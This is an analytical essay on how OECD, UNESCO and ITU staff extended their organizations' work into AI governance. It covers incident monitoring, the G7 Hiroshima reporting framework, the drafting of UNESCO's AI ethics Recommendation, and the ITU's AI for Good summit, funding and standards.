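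The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses news reports to track cases in which AI has caused harm (incidents) or could do so (hazards). OECD staff started with the media because companies do not disclose many incidents. Meanwhile, an expert group has worked on common definitions and a reporting format, using the monitor to test whether they fit real cases. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* reports the trend Cormann presented at a 2026 summit, in which the average number of cases per month rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Part of the rise must come from wider use of AI and journalists' growing interest in it. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI systems have become more dangerous, and they exclude cases the press did not report.

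The OECD also compares countries on AI research, investment, talent, adoption and policy in its AI Index. It has published the methodology, and it planned an interactive version for the end of 2026. Its AI Capability Indicators, first published in 2025, compare AI with human abilities in nine areas, such as language, vision and problem solving. They use five-level scales that the OECD developed with outside experts.

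The newest tool, the AI Policy Toolkit of 2026, lets officials search for examples and guidance that suit their own circumstances. It responds to the main difficulty governments reported when the OECD asked them in late 2023 about their experience with the principles, which was turning such general statements into practical measures. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, OECD staff developed it through interviews and workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, and contributors included Costa Rica, Japan, France and the Inter-American Development Bank. Few of the likely users in those regions belong to the OECD, so the toolkit also extends the staff's audience well beyond the organization's dues-paying members.

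### Company reports for the G7

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI, under the Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists eleven actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on them. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies followed the code. After a pilot, the OECD opened a reporting questionnaire in February 2025. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* mentions 20 pilot organizations in 10 countries and input from leading AI companies, so some of the companies that would fill in the questionnaire helped to design it.

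*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the questionnaire and the first 24 reports. The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on risk assessment, security, public documentation of AI systems, internal governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and wider social benefits. Companies could answer at any length, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused mainly on models. Several organizations marked multiple questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues found that companies benefited internally from the exercise, but that the loose format made reports hard to compare.

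By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organizations, many of which filed in both years. These included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea. Chinese developers were not eligible for the first round, which was limited to organizations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adhered to the Recommendation.

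The OECD does not review, screen or verify what companies submit, and it states that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. A report shows what a company is willing to say publicly about its safety practices, and readers can hold the company to that statement later, but the report doesn't establish that the company does what it describes.

Staff launched a second version in May 2026, with simpler questions for small firms, separate questions for developers and users of models, and coverage of AI agents. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) named about 55 organizations that had pledged to complete it. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the public list. Mistral AI, the French developer, had pledged but not filed. Organizations can file at any time, so some reports may simply be late.

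### Absorbing the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in June 2020 as a separate group of governments and experts, with its secretariat at the OECD. It grew out of a Canadian and French plan for an international panel on AI. GPAI and the OECD worked on overlapping subjects for four years. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, their members announced a merger under the GPAI name.

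The OECD's published merger plan promised lower costs and less duplication. OECD and GPAI countries would take part as equals, and new members would need the consensus of all existing ones. The partnership started with 44 member countries, including non-OECD countries such as India, Brazil, Senegal and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

OECD staff gained a good deal from the merger, which brought a possible rival into their own programme and let them claim to serve countries on six continents. That claim weakens the usual objection that the OECD is a club of rich states. OECD governments gave up some exclusivity, because under the plan India or Senegal can block a new member as easily as Germany can. As with the creation of UNAIDS, staff with an existing stake ended up running the combined body, but there is no sign that OECD staff resisted the merger.

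### The March 2024 submission to the UN

Shortly before the merger, OECD staff had to explain how their work related to the UN's. An expert body advising the UN Secretary-General had published an interim report listing fifteen functions that international AI governance might need. The UN office supporting the body asked the OECD and others for comments. The working party and its secretariat wrote the reply together, and the delegates considered it at two meetings.

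In the reply, the OECD (2024) reproduced the UN's table and added a column of its own, with an entry for every one of the fifteen functions. Most entries list existing OECD work, and nine also propose a "possible action". These three rows give the flavour:

| Function the UN body proposed | Work the OECD listed | What the OECD proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Review the world's AI policies at least every six months | A policy database, with a formal update every six months | Extend the database to more UN members and possibly brand it jointly |
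| Scan the horizon for risks that cross borders | An expert group on AI futures, created in 2023 for this purpose | Add a UN Secretariat representative to the group |
| Spread access to AI and its benefits | Studies of AI in education, health, finance and other sectors | No joint action; the UN could use the studies, and the task fits its mandate |

The reply reads as both an offer to cooperate and a claim that the work belongs to the OECD. The offers are real, and some are sensible. Governments already complete one survey for the OECD, and a second one for the UN would waste their time. The reply also accepts that the International AI Safety Report and the AI summits are credible options for some of the functions, and that existing standards bodies should keep their role in setting standards.

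But most of the offers keep an OECD product at the centre and invite the UN to join it. In horizon scanning, probably the most important of the three for advanced AI, the UN would get a seat in a group that the OECD created and supports with its staff. The opening comments divide the work similarly, crediting the UN with expertise in capacity building, social benefit and human rights law, and describing the OECD as a forum for expert analysis. Barnett and Finnemore would point out that whoever does the analysis has more say over what counts as a problem. Even under capacity building, the OECD listed nine of its own reports.

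National delegates considered the text, so the claim was the member governments' as well as the staff's. Rich countries have more influence in the OECD than in the UN, and had their own reasons to keep the work at the OECD. The UN created its own scientific panel anyway in 2025. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 drew on the OECD's index, incident monitor and Observatory. The OECD therefore remained a supplier of data, but did not get the joint arrangements it had proposed.

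### Staff initiative or government direction?

The evidence is mixed on whether governments or staff moved first. Governments chose AI as a subject in 2016, after Japan had pressed for it. But Carblanc raised the idea of a Recommendation well before the committee acted, and a staff presentation included the Observatory before the Council asked for anything like it. Carblanc made her proposal in front of the delegates and left the decision to them, so staff seem to have taken the initiative in a way that governments could see and could have stopped.

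The drafts are harder to attribute. OECD staff helped choose the expert group whose paper fed into the Recommendation, but the group included officials from member governments, and delegates approved the final text. Japan had circulated a list of principles two years before the group existed. That list copied the form of the OECD's privacy guidelines, so even the vocabulary it shares with the Recommendation does not clearly show who influenced whom. The language of growth and trust was standard at the OECD long before its work on AI, and its members had approved that language many times.

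The funding mostly suggests that governments prompted the OECD's AI work. Germany backed the programme on AI and work, and the Hiroshima questionnaire followed a G7 request. The Observatory has no obvious comparable donor, so it may have been funded from the ordinary budget, though this is a guess.

The best evidence of the OECD staff's influence is the expertise they built up. Governments supply most of the policy data and could in principle collect it elsewhere, but OECD staff designed the survey, keep the records and know the contact points. Lawmakers in Brussels and Strasbourg used the OECD's definition although nobody obliged them to. When the G7 wanted its code of conduct monitored in 2024, it asked the OECD, which already had an expert network, a website and years of contact with the companies. That request was government direction, but the staff's earlier work had made the OECD an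 obvious choice.

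## How did UNESCO's secretariat make AI a question of ethics within its mandate?

Before they turned to AI, UNESCO's staff had already expanded the organization's work into bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. The constitution does not mention bioethics, but UNESCO's member states adopted three declarations on it between 1997 and 2005. A committee of outside experts chosen by the Director-General drafted all three. Staff reused much of this method for AI, which led to the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that member states adopted in November 2021.

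### The bioethics precedent

Federico Mayor, a biochemist who became Director-General in the 1980s, worried that attempts in the United States to patent the human genome would turn it into a commercial product. He wanted UNESCO to prepare an international text on the genome, and in 1993 UNESCO set up the International Bioethics Committee, with 36 experts, to work out how to do so. UNESCO's member states adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in 1997, followed by declarations on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in general in 2005.

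In *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics*, Littoz-Monnet argues that the experts were useful to staff. They knew enough genetics to write a credible draft, and UNESCO's own officials did not. Four had won Nobel Prizes, so governments were inclined to trust the result. The experts also made moral choices look technical. Michèle Jean, a former president of the committee, said that leaving the draft to experts gave "an independent, depoliticized reading of the issue". Yet very few of the members were ethicists. Most were biologists, neurologists or doctors, so their scientific standing lent weight to moral judgments that science can't settle.

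The Director-General selected the committee's members from governments' nominees and prepared its agendas with its officers. Staff also presented genetics as a matter of human rights, which UNESCO's constitution does mention. From 2005 they helped governments set up national ethics committees, 14 of them by the time Littoz-Monnet wrote, and these committees became supporters inside the member states.

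A companion article, *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* (Littoz-Monnet, 2017), concludes that a secretariat can expand into a field outside both its mandate and its expertise. This goes further than Barnett and Finnemore, who trace staff influence to what staff themselves know, because on Littoz-Monnet's account staff only need to know which experts to recruit.

Littoz-Monnet's evidence comes partly from interviews with officials and former committee members, who have some reason to credit the experts. The best reason to think staff led is the claim that governments had little interest in international standards, and that claim comes from a UNESCO official. But governments nominated the experts and adopted the texts, and from 1998 they had their own bioethics committee. Littoz-Monnet counts that committee as part of the structure that staff built, but it also gave governments a way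 to check the experts' work.

### The same method, applied to AI

For AI, the first experts came from COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, an advisory body that UNESCO created in 1998. COMEST published a report on the ethics of robots in 2017, then began studying AI. At a panel in April 2019, whose transcript ITU published, COMEST's Peter-Paul Verbeek called AI "a technology of the mind" and described UNESCO as "all about the life of the mind". This argument for UNESCO's involvement would apply to nearly any digital technology.

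An earlier request from governments gave staff a better argument. The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005, had asked UNESCO to lead international work on the ethics of the information society, and the UN General Assembly confirmed the request in 2015. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document for the experts who would draft the text, cites this history. It also describes UNESCO as the only UN agency with a specialized mandate in the social and human sciences. UNESCO's claim to AI was therefore stronger than its claim to genetics, for which staff had to argue mainly from the constitution's general words about human rights.

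More organizations were also working on the subject this time. The OECD already had AI principles, and UNESCO had taken part in the expert group behind them. UNESCO's staff therefore stressed that their organization, unlike the OECD, had near-universal membership and gave poorer countries a place in the debate. The World Health Organization (WHO), which had competed with UNESCO over bioethics, was already preparing guidance on the ethics of AI in medicine.

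The drafts' document codes begin with "SHS/BIO". SHS is the Social and Human Sciences Sector, and BIO presumably refers to its bioethics staff. If so, the people who ran the earlier process also ran this one.

### Who wrote the Recommendation

Staff, outside experts and governments each had the text in their hands at some point between 2019 and 2021.

| Step | Date | Who held the pen |
|---|---|---|
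| Preliminary study | Finished by March 2019 | A COMEST working group |
| Decision to prepare a recommendation | November 2019 | Member states |
| Working document for the drafters | April 2020 | Secretariat |
| First version | March to May 2020 | 24 experts appointed by the Director-General |
| Revised draft | Sent to governments in September 2020 | The same experts, with finishing work by the Secretariat |
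| Draft for negotiation | January and February 2021 | Secretariat |
| Negotiated text | April to June 2021 | Member states |
| Adoption | 23 November 2021 | Member states |

UNESCO (2019) announced in March that the COMEST study recommended a new international instrument, and that the Executive Board would receive the study in April to open a discussion with governments about creating one. The General Conference agreed in November, calling the idea "timely and relevant" and asking the Director-General for a draft by 2021.

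The working document of April 2020, which Japan paid for, stated that the 24 experts were free to decide the content and structure, but it also gave them a provisional skeleton of the text, tables of possible principles and policy actions, and a reading list. The experts had about six weeks and met only online because of the pandemic, so they had good reason to use what staff had prepared.

Staff proposed three "foundational values": human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. They illustrated the scheme with a diagram that resembled UNESCO's emblem. They thought that other sets of AI principles had neglected the environment and that UNESCO could contribute there. The final text includes values close to all three. Staff also advised the experts not to attempt an authoritative definition of AI, and the final text has none.

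The experts finished their first version, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), in May 2020. A public consultation ran from June to August. Governments then received the revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and had until the end of December to comment.

Only 48 member states, about a quarter of the total, submitted comments, along with two observers. Many of them proposed specific changes to the wording. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the Secretariat spent January and February 2021 "addressing and integrating" the comments. Staff probably had the most direct control at this stage, because they decided how to reconcile the proposals before governments had met to discuss them. The remaining member states first gave their views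 during negotiations, after staff had revised the text.

### What governments changed

Around 300 people from 102 member states and 49 observers took part in the online negotiations. The Netherlands and Kuwait helped pay for the first session in April, and Japan for the second in June. The first session got through only a small part of the text, even though the Kuwaiti chair had persuaded delegates to propose only substantive amendments. Between the sessions, delegates held 12 days of informal talks and worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

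Some of the governments' changes were substantive. They replaced a reference to "harmonizing" legal norms on AI with softer language about developing norms, because UNESCO had no mandate to harmonize them. They removed references to rights from passages on access to information but kept privacy as a right. They also deleted the adjective describing AI systems because they could not agree between "technological" and "socio-technological", which would count the people and institutions around a system as part of it.

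Governments objected more to the draft's wording than to its structure. The text they adopted has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, as the draft did. Staff also won a small concession near the end. Delegates had decided to delete a list of the organizations that UNESCO would work with to promote the Recommendation, but after asking the head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector for clarification, they restored three names, COMEST and UNESCO's two bioethics committees.

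UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers ethical questions about AI "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate". Its policy areas nonetheless include the economy, labour and health as well as education, science and culture. Its principles include safety, fairness, human oversight and transparency, and it rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The long-term concerns in its opening section include the possibility that AI could challenge humans' "special sense of experience and agency". This concern is about how people understand themselves, which is quite different from the concern that they could lose control of an AI system. Barnett and Finnemore's warning about the World Bank in Lesotho applies here, since an ethics department will tend to find ethical problems.

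Member states adopted the text by acclamation but are free to ignore it. When journalists asked about this, UNESCO officials replied that governments knew the world "needs" the agreement, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). The reply isn't very reassuring, because some of the governments that adopted the text use AI for surveillance.

### Russia, Iran and the terms of the compromise

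According to the rapporteur's account, Russia and Iran raised the most objections. Both wanted to delete a phrase giving human rights precedence and to make the passage on open data subject to national law. Russia disliked the term "gender diversity". Iran wanted a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, and most governments answered that sanctions fell outside UNESCO's mandate. The two countries lost on all of these points, but Russia got the words "on a voluntary basis" added to the operative text, and Iran got a paragraph on the UN Charter and support for a reference to the right to development.

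In *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, Natorski (2024) used governments' written positions and recordings of the debates to explain how they still reached agreement. In his analysis, the main division was between "sovereignist" governments, which wanted each state to keep exclusive control over AI, and those that favoured common rules. Compromise was possible because the text drew on several moral traditions and because delegates could settle disputes with wording vague enough for both sides to accept. For example, some governments feared that ethical principles would displace human rights law, and the final passage on law and ethics gives both a role.

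In a later chapter, Natorski goes further, writing that Russia and Iran "consistently attempted to obstruct" the talks. The rapporteur, whose job was to record a consensus, describes a series of ordinary-looking amendments. Natorski's sources are better suited to judging intent. But other governments also entered reservations. Japan, for instance, thought it unwise to rule out legal personality for AI systems without an international consensus. So the obstruction seems real, but it was not the only reason the talks were slow.

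The dispute that mattered most for staff was about what would happen after adoption. The draft gave UNESCO two tools to develop, an ethical impact assessment and a method for assessing whether countries were ready for AI. Russia argued that evaluation was "not for UNESCO to do". Many governments disagreed and asked the Secretariat to speak. The Assistant Director-General replied that such practical tools were part of UNESCO's mandate and had many precedents. As a safeguard, governments had already agreed in the informal talks that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States". They thus let the staff describe the extent of their own mandate, but each government kept the right to stay out.

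### The assessments and the observatory

The Readiness Assessment Methodology is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Local experts collect the data, consult officials, companies and civil society groups, and write a report with recommendations for the government. Several dozen countries have started or finished one. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, is one of the outside donors. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO described the method as one of its tools for implementing the Recommendation and used it to explain the difficulties member states face.

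The ethical impact assessment covers a single AI system rather than a whole country. It is meant mainly for public bodies considering buying or using one. They answer questions about whom the system could affect and how well it follows the Recommendation's principles, ideally before anyone relies on it. The staff's working document already included "Ethical Impact Assessment" in its list of abbreviations, so the idea predates the expert group's first draft. UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a website launched in 2024, publishes the country reports and other material.

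UNESCO can't penalize anyone for a bad result. Bremmers-Carrasco (2025), reporting on a discussion chaired by a senior UNESCO official, notes that the organization can recommend and advocate principles but cannot impose strict regulations. A readiness report is therefore most useful to officials who already want to act and need evidence to show their colleagues. It is less useful as a check on governments that don't want to act, since they need not volunteer.

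The tools also show how much discretion staff have after governments finish negotiating. The legal scholar Amodio reads UNESCO's methods as treating AI systems as "sociotechnical assemblages", meaning that an assessor should examine people and institutions as well as the software. Delegates had left open whether AI systems should be understood this way when they deleted a word in 2021. If Amodio is right, staff rather than governments settled the question when they designed the tools. Their choice is sensible because the same software can be harmless in one office and harmful in another.

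Like the national bioethics committees, the assessments give UNESCO contacts in ministries who have an interest in its work continuing. Regional politics has also helped. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in their Santiago Declaration of 2023. Ministers adopted a plan for working together at a second summit, in Montevideo in 2024. But Natorski points out that Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean countries, which attended the first summit, are not among the 17 states carrying the work forward.

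UNESCO has since moved closer to legislation by publishing a guide for lawmakers. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Releases New Guide to Help Lawmakers Worldwide, Navigate AI Regulation*, the guide encourages parliaments to choose the mix of laws and policies that suits their country, provided that it respects human rights. This cautious advice avoids the quarrel over harmonized rules that governments had in 2021.

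### Gabriela Ramos's move from the OECD

Gabriela Ramos, the Assistant Director-General who defended the tools in June 2021, is a Mexican official who had joined UNESCO in 2020. Before that she was chief of staff at the OECD and its "sherpa", or chief negotiator, to the G20. She was therefore in a senior post there when the OECD and then the G20 endorsed AI principles. She still headed UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector in February 2024, when UNESCO listed her as a participant in its forum on AI ethics in Slovenia.

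Ramos may have brought part of the OECD's approach with her, but UNESCO's work on AI ethics began before she arrived. COMEST had already finished its study, and the General Conference had commissioned the Recommendation. The staff's working document, with its values and its impact assessment, came from the same earlier period. UNESCO's observatory and country reports do resemble things the OECD had done for years, and Mariagrazia Squicciarini, who ran the sector's executive office, was, like Ramos, a former OECD official. But UNESCO also had a seat in the OECD's expert group, so ideas could pass between the two organizations without anyone changing jobs.

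Her influence is easier to see in what came later, when a UNESCO sector used to drafting declarations started to produce questionnaires, country reports and an observatory, which is how the OECD usually works. The two organizations' texts still differed, since UNESCO's staff decided that defining AI was not their job, while the OECD's staff worked hard on a definition that legislators could copy.

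### Under a new Director-General

Ramos ran for Director-General in 2025 but withdrew. Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, succeeded Audrey Azoulay that November. Shortly before he took office, members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter brain activity. Outside experts again wrote the first draft, a method UNESCO has kept under several Directors-General since its work on the human genome.

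El-Enany inherited the AI tools and a budget strained by the coming US withdrawal. UNESCO also helps support the UN's new scientific panel on AI. In education, where UNESCO's mandate is clearest, *Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance* (2026) finds tensions between UNESCO's human rights principles, the priorities of its member states and the influence of large technology companies. These tensions are likely to grow if donors have to replace more of the money that member states used to pay.

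### How far staff led the way

By the five signs of staff initiative, UNESCO's staff seem to have led more clearly than the OECD's. Government delegates chose AI as a subject at the OECD, whereas UNESCO's advisory commission, COMEST, was studying it and calling for a new instrument before the General Conference had agreed to one. But COMEST's members are independent experts, so the first push may have come from them rather than from permanent staff. The Executive Board also discussed the plan before drafting began and could have stopped it.

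The drafting is the best evidence of staff influence. Staff wrote the document the experts worked from, and later the version that governments negotiated. The governments' 300 amendments show that they read that version closely, but its structure did not change.

UNESCO's vocabulary is less informative because, by 2019, the European Union and many companies were also discussing AI in the language of ethics and human rights, which UNESCO had used for decades.

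UNESCO's staff relied mostly on outside expertise at first and are now building their own through the readiness assessments. Governments with few AI specialists may come to depend on the resulting reports, while those with many can manage without them, so staff probably have more influence in Namibia than in the United States.

The funding is harder to interpret. COMEST's study came before the known contributions from Japan, the Netherlands and Kuwait, which suggests that donors supported a project already under way. But Japan had been promoting AI principles since 2016, so it had its own reasons to want a global text. It would be easier to judge how much of the initiative came from staff if we knew whether they asked Japan to pay for the working document or Japan offered.

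## How did the ITU move from telecommunications to AI?

The ITU held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017. Staff ran the global event without a decision on AI from the Plenipotentiary Conference, the member states' highest body, until members adopted their first general resolution on AI in 2022. Staff kept the summit running online during the pandemic, and by 2025 it had moved into Geneva's largest conference venue.

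The ITU had a sound technical reason to be interested in AI. Telecoms companies use machine learning to predict traffic and find faults, and AI services run over the networks that the ITU helps to standardize. But the summit had a broader purpose, which the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes as finding practical uses of AI for global challenges. The accompanying webinars cover health, food, education and disasters, all of which other UN agencies already work on. ITU staff dealt with the overlap by inviting those agencies to take part, and more than 50 UN bodies now support the AI for Good platform. This is orchestration in Abbott's sense, and it also gives possible rivals a reason not to object.

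### Permission from three conferences

The 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, in Bucharest, adopted six new resolutions, according to the ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026). One was Resolution 214, whose title pairs "artificial intelligence technologies" with "telecommunications/information and communication technologies". The ITU may therefore work on AI as it relates to telecommunications and ICT.

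How much the resolution allows depends on how broadly its last term is read. A narrow reading covers AI that helps run networks, while a broad reading covers nearly all AI, because nearly all software counts as information technology. Staff have generally acted on the broad reading, and members began openly disputing the interpretation in 2026.

The ITU has separate sectors for radio, technical standards and development, each with its own conference of members. The standards conference, held in New Delhi in 2024, adopted Resolution 101. Staff cite it as the basis for three tasks: supporting AI for Good, working with other standards bodies, and giving developing countries technical guidance on AI standards. A senior official of the ITU's standardization bureau later told the Council that the conference had instructed the bureau to support AI for Good, so staff could now describe the summit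 as something members had told them to do.

The development conference in Baku adopted Resolution 91 in 2025. Staff carry it out by using AI to plan digital infrastructure and make it more affordable, and by training officials. The resolution considerably widened the basis for the ITU's work on AI, because helping governments use AI is an open-ended task. Almost any ministry could use a training course, whereas only some countries want to write a standard for AI in mobile networks.

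### The 2025 inventory

In 2025 Bogdan-Martin started a review of everything the ITU did on AI. Staff found more than 100 activities. They assessed each one for strategic priority, potential to grow, risk, funding and the resources it needed, and considered whether to expand, maintain or close it. They also matched the activities to ITU and UN resolutions on AI. Some activities were older than the resolutions, so matching them could only justify them after the fact.

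Several of the activities are plainly telecoms work, such as using AI to map places where people live beyond mobile coverage and would miss a disaster warning. The map has results for 33 countries so far. Other activities have little to do with telecoms. The ITU is developing an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho with the UN's food agency. It runs a robotics contest for young people and a pitching competition for start-ups, and it helped lead the drafting of a joint statement on children's rights and AI. It also helps run the working group that coordinates AI among UN agencies.

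The review identified over 40 staff, about one in twenty at the ITU, as "active AI curators", mostly for AI for Good programming. The word "curator" suggests that many of them organize sessions alongside their other duties, so the figure does not mean that 40 people work full time on AI.

The figures for public participation also need some care. Bogdan-Martin reported to the Council that the summit and a UN digital conference held alongside it had over 11,000 participants in total in 2025, but ITU staff credited the whole number to the summit in a separate publication on AI standards. The platform's online community had 35,000 members according to a report of 23 March 2026, and 55,000 according to another a week later. The earlier report covers the period to December 2025, which may explain part of the gap. Neither membership figure shows how many people were active after signing up.

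### One million francs

In her March report, Bogdan-Martin wrote that resources had to keep pace with this activity, and referred the Council to a request for money. The ITU had ended 2025 with a surplus of over ten million Swiss francs. In ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), staff proposed to spend one million francs of this on "AI Initiatives", adding to an AI fund they had set up the year before. The sum is small, about 0.3 percent of two years' regular budget, but members showed what they thought of the work when they argued over it.

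ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) summarizes the discussion without naming most of the speakers. Several councillors supported the request because it would strengthen the ITU's position as a leader on AI within the UN. One asked exactly what the money was for, since voluntary contributions were supposed to pay for such initiatives. Another noted that AI had also received part of the 2024 savings and asked whether this would continue.

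The Deputy Secretary-General replied that the million would be working capital to cover gaps between annual sponsorship deals. The official from the standardization bureau added that about 20 new members had joined the ITU through AI for Good. New members normally pay fees, so AI brings the organization income as well as attention. This fits Niskanen's theory that bureaucrats try to increase their budgets.

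Some councillors still refused to decide without more detail. A smaller group met twice, and on 7 May the ITU secretariat issued a revised request. It renamed "AI Initiatives" as "AI for Good", and each use of the money now came under Resolution 101. The money would pay for 18 consultants and short-term staff in 2026 and 2027, whose tasks would include publicity, finding sponsors and recruiting members. That is about 55,000 francs per person over two years, so most contracts must be short or part-time. At the same session, councillors had praised the secretariat for cutting back on consultants elsewhere, and some wanted it to cut further.

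In Resolution 1439, the ITU Council approved the full million that staff had requested in March, but for a narrower purpose. It also newly required the Secretary-General to report to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November on the finances of AI for Good, including every voluntary and in-kind contribution, and to recommend how to sustain it.

Most of the summit's funding comes from sponsors. The entries marked for the 2025 summit in ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) add up to about 2.6 million francs, of which governments gave only a tenth. Switzerland was the largest sponsor, with 260,000 francs, just ahead of the law firm DLA Piper. China Telecom gave 187,500 and Microsoft 180,000. Organizations listed under China gave roughly 750,000 in total, as did those listed under the United States. Google separately gave 786,000 francs for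 AI and robotics skills, the largest single payment by a company to the ITU that year.

The 2026 summit also sold passes. The ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) lists free entry for government delegations and UN staff, discounts for the ITU's member companies, and two passes for each accredited charity.

Councillors discussing the financial plan for 2028 to 2031 disagreed about whether this arrangement should last. Several thought a dedicated AI fund was premature and wanted AI to remain voluntarily funded. Others answered that voluntary money was too unreliable for the ITU's ambitions and might be unfair to developing countries. The second group has a point, since sponsors pay for what interests them, but leaving AI out of the core budget also makes it possible for members to let the work shrink.

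### How companies and governments make a standard

Staff have much less control over the ITU's technical standards than over the summit. A standard usually begins with a written proposal from a company, ministry or research institute. The proposal goes to a study group, a committee of member states and companies responsible for one technical field. Members send further contributions, and an editor from among them combines these into a draft. When the study group agrees the draft is ready, a four-week comment period opens, and the standard takes effect if nobody raises a substantial objection. Standards that affect regulation or policy follow a slower route, in which a single government can block approval at the final meeting.

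ITU staff organize the meetings, manage the documents and publish the result. Unlike UNESCO's staff, they do not draft the text, but they can help start work on a new subject. Focus groups, which people from outside the ITU may join, do the preparatory work before a study group takes over. The ITU announced a focus group at the July summit on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf (ITU, 2026).

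JPEG AI, an image format that the ITU developed with two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC, is a good example of what the process produces. Ordinary JPEG compression uses fixed formulas to discard detail that viewers will hardly notice. JPEG AI uses a trained neural network, which can make the file smaller at the same visual quality. The standard specifies how devices must turn the compressed file back into a picture, so that an image saved with one company's software will open in another's. It is meant for makers of phones, cameras and image software. It is an AI standard because it uses AI to improve image compression, and it contains no rules on how anyone should develop or control AI systems.

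Recommendation F.748.44 is closer to governments' concerns. It covers benchmarking for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers now choose their own tests, and an agreed method would let buyers compare their models. The recommendation will have little effect unless developers or large customers use it. Benchmarks for these models also go out of date quickly, which is a problem for a standard that companies are supposed to rely on for years.

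### What the 470 standards are about

The ITU counts "over 470 AI standards and related publications", including ones still in development. Bogdan-Martin's report describes AI work in eight of the standards sector's study groups.

| Study group | Field | Main work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Network operation | Tools for using machine learning to run and manage networks |
| 5 | Environment | Assessing the environmental impact of AI systems |
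| 11 | Signalling and testing | AI tools for testing networks; ways to monitor machine learning |
| 12 | Quality of service | Predicting call and speech quality |
| 13 | Future networks | Load balancing; generative AI in telecoms; communication between AI agents |
| 17 | Security | Threats, trust and identity for AI agents |
| 20 | Smart cities | AI in city services |
| 21 | Multimedia | JPEG AI; robots and other "embodied" AI |

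Half of these groups deal with network operation or quality. The multimedia group has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, about a third of the total. In the radio sector, separate groups study AI for monitoring the spectrum, predicting how radio waves travel, and making television programmes.

The ITU does not publish a breakdown of the 470 into specialized and general-purpose AI, and the groups are an imperfect guide. F.748.44, for example, belongs to a series on multimedia services but has little to do with video, so some of the multimedia group's 150 must concern AI models in general. The work on agents in groups 13 and 17 also matters for advanced AI, because people will need to know which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it. Still, most of the listed subjects are older telecoms problems to which AI can be applied, and standards for general-purpose AI are probably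 a small minority.

Network engineers need standards such as an agreed method of load balancing. But the total of 470 is a poor measure of how much the ITU does to govern AI, and it is misleading in a request for resources that gives no breakdown.

ITU staff have done more of their own work related to the standards. They worked with ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE to create a database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications, which should help companies find what already exists. They also organized a collaboration on detecting deepfakes, which has produced two papers.

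### The AI for Good Global Commission

In early July 2026, Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that the ITU was bringing technology executives and heads of state together in a new body. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Bogdan-Martin is the permanent vice-chair, and the ITU provides the secretariat. The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July.

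Bogdan-Martin did not mention the Commission in her AI report to the Council three months earlier. The Commission's members appear to have joined by invitation. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, states in *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) that the ITU invited Teo to be a founding member. The ITU modelled the Commission on the Broadband Commission, which it has run with UNESCO for more than 15 years.

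The Commission has just over 40 members. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* mentions executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, alongside heads of state and UN leaders. Insurgente's *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026) counts 44 members, 27 of them from private companies and investment funds. Insurgente, a Spanish outlet, calls its work "counter-information", so the exact count deserves some caution, but other coverage also reports that companies are heavily represented.

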